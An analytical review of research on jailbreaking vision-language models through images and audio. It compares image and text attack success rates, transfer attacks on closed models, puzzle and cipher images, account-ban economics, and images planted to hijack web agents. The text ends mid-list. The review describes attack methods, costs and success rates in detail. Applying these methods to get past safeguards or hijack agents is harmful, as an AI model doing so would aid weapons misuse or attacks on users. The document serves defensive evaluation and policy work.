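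These figures are for cyber tasks, and the lag in biology could differ. Developers of open models may be able to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less. AISI's trends report describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering worked in open protein models, but that its effects might not survive further training by users. If filtering also works well for language models, open models will be a poorer substitute for biological requests than for cyber requests.

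### Where the argument holds

The argument was strongest when AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get a leading system to answer biological requests, using a publicly known weakness. Few people seeking to misuse the system could have managed an image jailbreak but been unable to exploit that weakness. The argument's strength now depends much more on the model and the request.

| Model and date | Help the user wants | Does the argument hold? |
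|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Anything the user can ask for in words | Yes, because the user can remove the refusals |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Written help with weapons or cyberattacks | Largely, because finding a universal jailbreak costs under $300 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025 | Written help with lesser harms | Probably, but images worked about as well as text |
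| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Written help with weapons or cyberattacks that weaker models could also give | Yes, because the user can go to a weaker model |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Written help with weapons or cyberattacks that no weaker model could give | Unproven |
| Any model that accepts images | Help that depends on seeing something | Not as stated, though a typed jailbreak with an honest photograph may be enough |

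The unproven case matters most, because it concerns the most capable models and the most dangerous requests. FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000 shows that universal jailbreaks are hard to find with FAR.AI's tools, but not whether attacking with images would be cheaper than attacking with text. The studies that compare images with text used older models and mostly less serious requests.

A developer that strengthens its defences against text attacks can't safely use the critics' argument to justify leaving images unguarded. For the best-defended models, the argument now depends on whether their safeguards work as well on images as on text.

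## Whether safeguards are weaker for images than for text

The modality gap is the difference in how often a safeguard fails when the same request comes as an image rather than as text. ("Modality" means a kind of input, such as text, images or sound.) For a model $m$:

$$G(m) = A_{image}(m) - A_{text}(m)$$

Each $A$ is an attack success rate. If a trick works on 30% of requests as a picture and on 10% as typed text, the gap is 20 percentage points. A large positive gap on the best-defended models would undermine the argument that image jailbreaks add little.

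A 90% success rate for an image attack does not alone show that safeguards are weaker for images than for text, because the same attack typed as text might succeed 95% of the time.

### Why images might get through more easily

The usual explanation for weaker image safeguards is the way models are trained. Developers use huge amounts of image data to teach a model to read pictures, but Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OmniSafeBench-MM* that refusal training usually relies on text. The model may therefore understand a request in a picture without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

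Input filters can also miss harmful requests in images. A safety classifier that checks only typed text will not flag "please answer the question in the picture". The developer can add software that extracts words from images, but it will miss a request that uses symbols or objects instead of words.

Some requests are dangerous only when the model combines the text with the image. "How do I grow more of this?" is harmless with a photograph of tomatoes but may be harmful with one of a bacterial culture. A filter that checks the text and the image separately could pass both.

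These explanations call for different fixes. Adding images to refusal training should help with the first but not the second, because a text-only filter can't check images however well the developer trains the model behind it. The third needs a safeguard that checks the whole request at once.

### The same trick in text and in pictures

The best direct comparison of image and text attacks is *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which tried four kinds of image attack on six models and built a text version of each attack. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models.

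In the "visual cipher" attack, symbols stand for the words of a request and a second picture gives the key. The text version uses nonsense words and a typed key. With five attempts per request, the visual cipher succeeded at least once on 40.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, and the text cipher on 10.7%. With one attempt each, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. The percentages fit a set of 159 requests, which would mean that 65 succeeded within five attempts with pictures and 17 with text.

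The other attacks replaced a harmful object in a scene with a harmless one, replaced harmful words inside a picture such as a book cover, or hid a concept in a riddle. In each case, the model had to infer what was missing. This table gives the modality gap for every pair, calculated from the published best-of-five rates. A positive number means the attack succeeded more often through images than through text.

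| Model | Cipher | Replaced object | Replaced words | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +30.2 | −4.0 | +4.8 | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.2 | −6.8 | −26.0 | −15.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.5 | −5.4 | −2.5 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.6 | +6.1 | +22.0 | −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.5 | +2.1 | +19.1 | −23.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.6 | +26.6 | +29.6 | no text figure |

The gap for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Azulay and colleagues quote in their abstract, is the largest of the 23. Attacks worked better through images in 11 comparisons and through text in 12, and the average gap is less than half a point. The study therefore shows that safeguards can be much weaker for images with a particular model and trick, but not that they are generally weaker. The pattern also differs from one model to the next.

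A user who wants forbidden help can choose whichever attack works best, so it is also worth comparing the best typed attack on each model with the best of the four image attacks:

| Model | Best typed attack | Best image attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% (riddle) | 40.9% (cipher) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% (cipher) | 97.5% (cipher) |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% (riddle) | 14.4% (replaced words) |
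| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% (cipher) | 86.2% (cipher) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% (cipher) | 87.4% (cipher) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0% (replaced words) | 48.6% (replaced words) |

Typed riddles worked almost as well as the visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 30-point gap shrinks to about one point. This comparison is rougher than the first because the riddle attack counted as a success if any combination of several riddles worked, which could allow more than five tries. An older attack that puts the request into a picture as plain text also did slightly better on Claude Haiku 4.5, at 45.9%.

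Images were clearly the better choice for attackers only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the study gives no typed riddle result for that model. Still, if the numbers are right, a developer who tested it only with typed attacks would have thought it far safer than it was.

### When a model fails to understand the picture

A low success rate for images doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards worked. The model may have misread the picture. We can split the success rate into two parts:

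$$A = u \times c$$

Here $u$ is the share of requests that the model interprets correctly, and $c$ is the share of those that it answers, so only $c$ measures the safeguard.

Suppose a model works out 95% of the requests hidden in typed riddles and complies with 20% of those, so the attack succeeds 19% of the time. With picture riddles, it works out only 50% of the requests but complies with 38% of those, so the success rate is again 19%. The modality gap is zero, but the model is nearly twice as likely to comply with a request it has worked out if the request came in a picture. If its successor had the same safeguards but could work out 95% of the picture riddles, the image attack would succeed about 36% of the time.

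Those numbers are invented, but Azulay and colleagues found that models misunderstood riddles more often in pictures than in text. They warn that image attacks may become more effective as models' vision improves. Ford and colleagues' hand-written pairs have the same problem.

Azulay and colleagues also looked inside open-weight models for signs of understanding without refusal. In the middle layers of one small Qwen model, words for a dangerous object still ranked high when the pictures showed a harmless object in its place. In a separate analysis, the internal signal associated with refusal was much weaker for these pictures than for openly harmful ones. The models seemed to understand what was meant without treating it as something to refuse. This fits the explanation about training, but the work is preliminary and covers no closed models.

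### Larger studies and what they compare

Few of the HarmBench requests concern mass-casualty weapons. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study listed on the NeurIPS 2025 conference programme, uses 1,900 prompts, of which 1,000 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 1,900, 190 are typed, 570 are images and 1,140 are audio.

Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, tested image attacks on two versions of Llama 4, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o. An attack that splits the key words of a request across several small pictures succeeded on up to 89% of weapons prompts to Llama 4. No image attack succeeded on more than 24% of weapons prompts to GLM-4.5V or GPT-4o. They report that typed prompts had minimal success, and 0% on some models.

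The comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a picture from the effect of disguising the request, because the typed prompts stated the request openly while the image prompts disguised it. Breaking up the same words in typed text might also have worked. A fair test would need at least three versions: an open typed request, a disguised typed request and a disguised request in a picture. The modality gap is the difference between the last two.

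Kumar and colleagues also left out types of image prompt that had worked poorly on the models they were testing. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it raises the measured success rates. The 89% is the success rate of a selected attack on the most vulnerable models in the study, and is weak evidence of how well image attacks work in general.

In some of the audio prompts, a computer voice read the request aloud with no disguise. This worked for 25% of weapons prompts to GPT-4o's audio version and 19% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an added echo, the rate rose to 74% on GPT-4o's audio version and was 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kumar and colleagues compare the 74% with 0% for typed requests to GPT-4o, but the typed requests went to a different version of the model from the spoken ones. The result for plain speech is still concerning because reading a request aloud takes no special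 skill.

Two bigger collections are useful for other purposes. *PHANTOM* (Khodadadi, Dore and colleagues, 2026) released 47,524 pairs of a prompt and an image, based on 7,826 harmful aims, to give researchers a large shared set of attacks. It also tested the pairs on nine open-weight models and six closed ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to see which attacks carry over from open models to closed ones. Jia and colleagues put 13 attacks and 15 defences into one toolbox and ran it on 18 models, so that researchers could compare methods on equal terms.

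| Study | What it compares | Can it show a modality gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Azulay and colleagues | The same trick in pictures and in text | Yes |
| Ford and colleagues | Hand-written pairs with the same strategy | Yes, though not for biology or cyber |
| Kumar and colleagues | Disguised pictures and open typed requests | Only together with the effect of the disguise |
| Khodadadi and colleagues | Image attacks across models | No |
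| Jia and colleagues | Image attacks, defences and models | No |

Ford and colleagues' findings and the mixed results from Azulay and colleagues are fairly good evidence against the claim that all models have much weaker safeguards for images than for text. Neither study settles whether image safeguards are weaker for weapons requests to the best-defended models of late 2026, because the newest models compared date from early 2026 or before.

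The PHANTOM collection may also reduce the work attackers have to do. Making thousands of image attacks takes a lot of computing, and Khodadadi and colleagues published theirs so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat that work. Anyone can download the files, including attackers, but developers can also use them to test and train their safeguards.

### Why a judge's "success" may not be usable help

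Azulay and colleagues used a stricter standard than many studies. Three AI models judged each answer on a four-point scale, from refusal to full compliance, and only an answer with clear, useful and actionable information counted as a success. The judges agreed unanimously 84.3% of the time. (Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also targets of the attacks, which is awkward but probably affects the text and image results alike.)

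One of their published successes was a request to GPT-5.2 for tools that collect email addresses from websites. The model named well-known programming tools, and all three judges scored this as full compliance. The answer did give what the prompt asked for, but anyone could have found the same tools with a web search.

Kumar and colleagues used a judge that assessed only whether a response was inappropriate. For one Llama 4 model, it counted 305 of 760 responses as successful attacks, and 155 of those were instructions with a warning. Nobody tested whether the instructions were correct. In the paper's example of a "toxic" phrase hidden in a picture, the phrase is "tax deductions" and the request is for a guide to maximising profits.

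Jia and colleagues propose separate scores for how much harm an answer could do (from minor harm to one person up to catastrophe), whether it addresses the request, and how detailed it is. This would stop a vague answer about a bioweapon from counting the same as a detailed insult, but none of the scores directly checks whether the answer is correct.

For cyberattacks, testers can check whether the help works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-step test that the company's outside testers use. They first check whether a jailbreak gets the model to do things its policies forbid. Then they measure how much ability the jailbroken model has lost by having it try to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. This second step uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 such flaws, and software verifies how far the model got on each. Four outside companies found no jailbreak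 of Astra that met this standard. OpenAI's own searches did find some jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them.

Checking whether the answers would work matters more for image attacks than for typed ones, because decoding a picture can use up some of the model's capacity or introduce mistakes. Suppose an image attack gets answers to 40 of 100 weapons requests, but experts find that only 10 of those answers would work. A typed attack gets answers to 20 of the same requests, and 12 would work. The modality gap is then 20 percentage points in favour of images if every answer counts, but 2 points in favour of text if only working answers count.

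Even a correct answer may not help an attacker much. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated advice tailored to each step, so a single answer that gets past one safeguard is less worrying. A test of five separate attempts at one question doesn't measure whether an image jailbreak would keep working throughout such a project. For serious misuse, the most informative score would be the share of whole tasks an attacker completes, compared between text and images on the same tasks.

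### Filters that read the question and filters that read the answer

An input classifier that reads only text can miss a request in a picture. An output classifier reads the answer, which is usually ordinary text, so it doesn't matter whether the question was typed, spoken or written in symbols.

Azulay and colleagues tested a small output classifier on answers they had obtained with their visual cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged a refusal. They therefore recommend output classifiers as an extra defence that needs few resources and doesn't require rebuilding the model that reads the pictures.

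An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a model's own refusals stop 90% of typed attacks but only 60% of image attacks. An input classifier then stops 80% of the remaining typed attacks and none of the image attacks. An output classifier stops 95% of the remaining attacks of both kinds, and the three safeguards fail independently.

| | Typed attacks that succeed | Image attacks that succeed | Gap |
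|---|---|---|---|
| Without the output classifier | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| With the output classifier | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 points |

The output classifier makes both kinds of attack much harder and almost eliminates the difference between their success rates in percentage points. But an image attack is still 20 times as likely to succeed. An attacker would need about 1,000 typed attempts on average, or 50 with images. If the service bans accounts after a hundred suspicious attempts, most attackers who use images will succeed before they are banned, while most who type will not. Tests on a model without its classifiers, which are common in research, can therefore overstate the absolute risk from images and still show correctly which kind of attack is easier.

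The example also assumes that the safeguards don't share weaknesses. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers to avoid shared weaknesses. If a trick that fools the refusals also tends to fool the output classifier, more attacks will get through than the multiplication gives.

Output classifiers can miss a dangerous exchange when the dangerous part is in the picture. Suppose a user shows a model a picture of some apparatus and asks what to change, and it replies, "Turn the left dial down and wait longer." The answer doesn't reveal what the apparatus is for, so the classifier would also need the picture or an accurate description of it. The user might also ask for the answer in a form that the classifier handles badly, such as a code. The attacks in Azulay and colleagues' test did not do this.

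Other defences change how the model handles the request. One in Jia and colleagues' toolbox has the model check itself by reconsidering the request as text alone, so that refusals learned from text may work. The text description has to preserve whatever made the picture dangerous, which is easy for a photographed sentence but hard for a bench full of glassware. Jia and colleagues also found that some defences greatly reduced harmful answers but made the models less helpful.

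### What OpenAI has published about image coverage

In its vision tests, OpenAI sent GPT-6 Astra forbidden requests that combined text with pictures and measured how often the model responded safely. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In discussing the vision results for the GPT-6 models, OpenAI mentions hate and erotic content but not biology or cyberattacks.

For those two subjects, its detailed results come from jailbreak prompts written by other AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the prompts about the most severe biological requests, and Astra refused 98.2%. For cyber requests, Sol refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so Sol's low scores don't represent normal use. These tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public service, and OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention images.

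If the prompts were all typed, the gap between image and text safeguards could be larger on Astra than on any earlier OpenAI model. A typed attack that succeeded about 90% of the time on Sol succeeds about 2% of the time on Astra. If an image version still succeeded 30% of the time, an attacker would have had no reason to use it on Sol but would clearly prefer it on Astra. The new training may instead have carried over to images and left no gap.

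Astra's classifiers for biological and cyber misuse check the user's messages and the model's answers. A fast classifier first looks for material on these subjects and passes anything it flags to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside Astra as it writes and pauses the answer if they suggest harmful content is coming. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of this system whether any of these classifiers receive the images in a conversation.

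Much of the safeguard system should still work when its classifiers can't see the images. OpenAI gives advice on fixing an experiment with a respiratory virus as an example of what it restricts, and a classifier would normally recognise such advice from the answer. An answer that refers only to "the left dial" would be harder to catch. Monitoring the model's internal patterns might help here, because the model processes the picture even if the classifier doesn't. But the refusal signal that Azulay and colleagues studied was weaker when the danger was only implied by a picture, so a monitor trained on text might miss some of these cases too.

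OpenAI could measure the gap between its text and image safeguards by testing the same biological and cyber jailbreak prompts as text and as pictures of that text, with the classifiers on and off, and publishing the four success rates.

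## What an attacker needs to reach closed frontier models

A weak image safeguard only helps an attacker who can find an image that gets past it. The weights of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 stay on their developers' servers, so an outsider has to search for that image without access to the weights.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker gets | Attacks it permits |
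|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every internal value, including gradients | Optimising an image directly, or removing the refusals |
| Fine-tuning service | A private version of the model, trained on the attacker's examples | Weakening the refusals, if the developer doesn't catch the training data |
| Output probabilities | Scores for the words the model might write next | Estimating gradients from many small tests |
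| Plain queries | Finished answers only | Trial and error, or sending an image built on another model |
| Consumer app | Finished answers, after the app has perhaps resized or re-encoded the image | The same, with less control over the pixels |

Output probabilities help an attacker because they show small improvements. If changing a pixel makes "Sure" slightly more likely and "Sorry" slightly less, the attacker learns that the change helped even though the model still refuses. Without the probabilities, the attacker sees only two refusals that look much the same.

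Estimating gradients takes many queries. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so testing each one separately would take about 150,000 queries for a single optimisation step. Better methods change many values at once and need far fewer queries, but *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still says they require a lot of computation.

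In a transfer attack, the attacker instead optimises an image on open-weight models, then sends it to the closed model. This takes few queries and gives the developer little to notice. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues catalogue, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, 4 assume something in between, and 9 test several levels. White-box results apply to closed models only if the images transfer.

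### Schaeffer's negative result

The most thorough test of transfer for jailbreaks is by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open-weight models and looked for universal jailbreaks in the form of a single image. To build one, they collected pairs of a harmful request and a helpful answer, then searched for the image that made those answers most likely:

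$$\min_{x}\; -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{request}_n, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $n$ indexes the pairs, $m$ indexes the models under attack, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives the answer. Claude 3 Opus then scored whether the replies were both harmful and helpful.

Schaeffer and colleagues first optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Each image worked on the model it was built for, usually within 500 steps, but not on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then optimised single images against groups of eight models. Each of these images worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

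In these tests, attack images transferred only between near-identical models. One test used models that started out the same and differed only in some extra training data. An image optimised on one of them raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model under attack. Another test used an image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data. By the third pass, the model scored only about 40% with that image, compared with 30% without an attack. But images optimised on eight near-identical models transferred strongly to most other near-identical models.

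These exceptions matter for a company that builds its product by lightly retraining an open-weight model, because attackers can download a closely related model. They matter less for a frontier model whose developer has released nothing similar. Further training can also make an attack image stop working, even if the developer doesn't know about the attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may have too many possible pictures to choose from. A typical optimised text attack chooses among roughly $10^{100}$ strings, while a 512 by 512 picture has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. The optimiser can therefore find a picture that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight, without finding a weakness that all models share. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

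Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show transfer is impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and all their targets were open-weight models. Still, their results are good evidence that the standard method fails, and anyone who claims transfer to closed models has to account for them.

### What "over 90% success" meant

In March 2025, Li and colleagues reported success rates of 94% to 95% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, all closed OpenAI models. These results don't settle the question because the study measured something else.

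Li and colleagues paired 100 ordinary pictures with 100 target pictures. They used three open-weight image encoders to alter each ordinary picture until the encoders represented random crops of it similarly to the target. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then had the closed model describe the altered picture and the target. The attack counted as a success if an automated judge scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so success didn't require the model to answer a harmful request.

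A score of 0.3 is also a lenient threshold. The team labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 82% of cases, more than half in 54% and all of them in 13%. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), retested the attack with a threshold of 0.9 and found a success rate of 4.7% on GPT-4o.

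Attacks of this kind have since improved. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested a new version in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026), using 1,000 pairs of pictures and a threshold of 0.5. It succeeded on 56% to 61% of pairs with three GPT-5.6 models, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also ran the 2025 attack on slightly older models, where it succeeded on 29% of pairs with GPT-5.5 and 54% with Claude Opus 4.8. In 2025 Claude models had been much harder to fool than OpenAI's, so resistance in one generation of a developer's models is little evidence that the next generation will resist too.

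Resizing and re-encoding would not stop these attacks reliably. The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, well below the size at which Anthropic's and OpenAI's services start to shrink them. Jia, Qin and colleagues also tried cleaning the pictures before six closed models saw them, using 100 pairs:

| Treatment of the picture | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
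| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a purpose-built cleaning program | 58.7% |

Optimised pixels can change how closed models describe an image. That could matter when the attacker and the user are different people. But a user who wants help with a weapon already knows what is in their own photograph, so they gain nothing when the model describes it wrongly.

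The two sets of results are compatible. Image encoders from different companies all learn to recognise cakes and children, so if a picture is pushed towards "cake" in several open encoders, a closed encoder may also recognise it as cake. A jailbreak must also stop the language model from refusing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that transfer failed even between models with the same encoder, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder is connected to the language model.

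### Optimised images that aim for harmful answers

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to overcome the transfer problem Schaeffer had found. They rotated, scaled and moved the image at random during optimisation, penalised noisy pixels, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. A single image optimised on one small Qwen model then got harmful answers from other open-weight models on 71% of requests in one benchmark, up from 41% without an attack. On a benchmark with more openly harmful requests, the rate rose from 6% to 52%. Transfer between open-weight models is therefore easier than Schaeffer's results suggested.

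The results on closed models were much weaker:

| Closed model | Without an attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |

All three are small, cheap models, and the image raised their rates of harmful answers by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Cui and colleagues report that Gemini gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests with the image and 28% without any attack, so the 42% alone would overstate the image's effect.

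Optimised images have also had some success on larger closed models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes images optimised on a Qwen model, with pixels allowed to change twice as much as usual. On average, the images got unsafe answers for 17% of requests to GPT-4o, 30% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates depended heavily on the benchmark, ranging from 11% to 59% on Gemini, and all three models are now old.

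*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that optimised images can jailbreak current models. The team found that two jailbreak images for the same model can be joined by a curved path of images, nearly all of which also jailbreak it. This gives an attacker many candidates, and the team searched the path for those most likely to work on other models. Their images got harmful answers on 42% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judged by GPT-6. FigStep, an older attack that puts the request into the picture as text, succeeded on 17% and 20%.

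This result is less alarming for weapons and cyberattacks partly because the benchmark's 13 categories of harm include financial advice, legal opinions, health consultations and political lobbying. Attacks seeking financial advice succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 66% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the highest rates for either model. Cui and colleagues dropped financial, legal and health advice from one of their benchmarks because models may reasonably differ on whether such answers are harmful, which could inflate the success rate.

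The second is that the attack relies on the target model's responses, so it isn't a pure transfer attack. For each target model, Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers, one to predict whether the model would answer and one to predict whether the answer would be harmful. To train them, an attacker needs a collection of jailbreak images and a record of how the target responded to each. To collect that record, the attacker has to send many suspicious images to the developer, and a success rate for the finished images doesn't count these.

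If other teams can reproduce this result, optimised images can get some forbidden answers from at least two recent closed models. None of these studies shows that such images can get usable help with weapons from the best-defended models.

### Why readable pictures are the practical choice

Attacks that use a picture of words, a diagram or a puzzle transfer between models because developers want every model to read such images correctly. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the encoder, and the file still works after resizing and compression as long as a person could still read it.

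*GAMBIT* (2026), for example, presents a harmful request as a game with a puzzle image. Images that had worked on GPT-4o also had a high success rate, without changes, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 Vision and an open-weight Qwen model. Even optimised images seem to become more like text. When Cui and colleagues optimised their image to keep working after rotation and scaling, patterns resembling text began to appear in it. They suggest that these patterns transfer between models because so many models learn to read text in pictures.

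Readable attacks are also cheap. *TYPO* (2026), which studies jailbreaks of image generators through text-heavy requests, reports an average of 2.61 queries and less than $0.04 per harmful request on GPT-Image-2. The outputs were pictures, so the result is not evidence about weapons advice, but it shows how little an attack may cost when it needs no access to the model's internals. Anyone can also start from the tens of thousands of ready-made image attacks in the PHANTOM collection.

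The main drawback of readable attacks is that they usually need a new picture for each request, while one optimised image can work for many. This matters to a researcher testing 500 requests, but someone with a single project can easily make a few pictures. Developers can also train models to refuse well-known tricks, which may be why FigStep did poorly on GPT-5.6. An attacker then has to find a new trick, which takes imagination and patience but not a powerful graphics chip.

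### How bans change the odds

Each failed attempt on a closed model gives the developer a chance to notice. Suppose every query has a chance $p$ of success, and after every failure the developer closes the account with chance $q$. Let $P$ be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account. They either succeed at once, or fail, keep the account and face the same situation again:

$$P = p + (1-p)(1-q)P$$

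Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}$$

With $p$ = 1%, the results are:

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | Success with five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 97% |
| 5% | 17% | 60% |
| 20% | 5% | 22% |

The column for five accounts is $1-(1-P)^5$. At a 5% ban chance, one account lasts about 17 queries on average.

A success rate of 1% per attempt is plausible for automated attacks on well-defended models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Claude models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five AI judges confirmed 3,217 harmful answers in all. That is at most about 1.6% of attempts, assuming there were at least 200,000. The rate for serious requests could be lower on some models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers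 on exploit development and ransomware, but both Fable models had rates near zero there. Skilled attackers who learn from each failure would do better than this average.

The formula makes several assumptions, and some favour the attacker:

- The attacker never runs out of time or money, and $p$ stays the same. In practice, OpenAI patches jailbreaks as people report them, so $p$ can fall during a long campaign.
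- The five accounts are independent. If they share a payment card, a device or a distinctive style of attack, one ban may close them all, and the 60% drops back towards 17%.
- The developer acts only after failures. A classifier may also catch a successful attack later, though perhaps after the attacker has saved the answer.
- One success is enough. This may be true of a short piece of code, but OpenAI argues that a biological weapon would probably take repeated advice.

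The last assumption makes a big difference. Suppose the attacker needs 50 more answers and has a jailbreak that works every time. If each exchange carries a 5% chance of a ban, the account has an 8% chance of surviving all 50. If each carries a 0.1% chance, the account has a 95% chance of surviving. Developers therefore have reason to look for successful jailbreaks in their records as well as failed ones.

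Bans are especially effective against attacks that need many queries. Suppose an attacker has to send 1,000 failing images to estimate gradients or to train classifiers like those of Zhang and colleagues. If each failing image carries a 0.1% chance of a ban, the attacker has a 37% chance of keeping the same account. At 5% per image, the chance is practically zero. Attackers who build their images entirely on open-weight models avoid this problem because their failed attempts can't get them banned.

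Developers can't set $q$ very high, because honest users trigger refusals too. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban, a biology student who got 20 mistaken refusals in a year would have a 64% chance of losing the account. A better rule would make a ban much more likely after an obvious jailbreak than after a clumsy question, but this depends on how well the developer can tell them apart. Optimised or puzzle-like images may help the developer do so, since few honest users send them.

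Enforcement already limits what researchers test. When Cui and colleagues tested closed models, they left out the most harmful requests, partly to reduce the risk of being blacklisted by the companies. They also toned down a phrase in their prompt to avoid keyword filters. Their success rates on closed models are therefore for milder requests than their rates on open-weight models. Studies that use ordinary accounts will tend to have the same bias, leaving out the requests that matter most for serious misuse.

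### Identity checks and restricted access

The ban formula also gives the number of accounts an attacker should expect to use, which is $1/P$. With a 17% chance per account, that is about six. If a new account takes ten minutes to set up, the attacker should expect to spend about an hour. If the developer checks identity documents and a convincing false identity takes two days to arrange, that rises to about twelve days. Many more people can spare an hour than twelve days, even though the image and the model's safeguards are the same.

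Identity checks also deter people who could spare the time, because an attempt under a real name can lead back to them. They work less well against someone who buys or steals an established account. A stolen account may attract less suspicion than a new one, since it has a long record of ordinary use.

A developer can go further and offer its most dangerous abilities only to organisations it has vetted. If those abilities are in a separate model that ordinary accounts can't call, no picture sent from an ordinary account can reach them. But if the public and restricted services run the same model behind different filters, a jailbreak that beats the public filters may still give an attacker much of the restricted help. The vetted organisations also become targets, because one stolen login could give an attacker all of the restricted help without a jailbreak.

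Obstacles such as bans and identity checks only affect attackers who need their own account with a closed model. They don't affect someone whose request an open-weight model can answer, or someone who plants an image for another person's agent to read, since that agent runs on the victim's account.

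## Third-party images aimed at agents that use screens

The argument that image jailbreaks add little relies on the user having alternatives, such as typing a jailbreak or using an open-weight model. Neither helps someone who wants to control another person's agent.

### What changes when the user is the victim

Suppose a thief wants to read a stranger's email. An open-weight model with no refusals will write whatever the thief asks for, but only the stranger's own agent can open the mailbox, because the stranger has logged it in. If the thief plants an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent obeys, the thief can use the stranger's logins, files and payment cards.

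An attacker can steal data without asking the agent for anything forbidden. Forwarding an email is ordinary work for an agent, so a classifier that looks for weapons advice wouldn't block it. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench* that most guard models are designed to stop harmful answers, not malicious tasks that look like normal use.

Bans by the model's developer also lose much of their force, because a planted image fails on the victims' accounts. If 20,000 agents load a page and the attack works on 0.5% of them, the attacker gets 100 hijacked agents without ever having opened an account with the developer. (The shopping site or advertising network that carries the image can still remove it and ban whoever uploaded it.)

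The argument for giving third-party attacks priority is that an attacker blocked by an agent's defences can't get the same access by switching models, as a user seeking forbidden help can. The attacker has to find another way to reach the victim, such as phishing or malware.

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. One that can only shop will waste its owner's money, while one that can run commands on an important computer could contribute to serious misuse. Agents are also becoming more exposed to these attacks. OpenAI describes its new "dots", which run on GPT-6 Astra, as always-on agents, and an agent that works all day will load many pages with nobody watching.

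### One step of a screenshot agent

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, divide each step of a typical web agent into four stages. Suppose the owner has asked for a cheap rug:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the shop's page. In many agents it also lists the things that the agent could click on, and gives each one a label.
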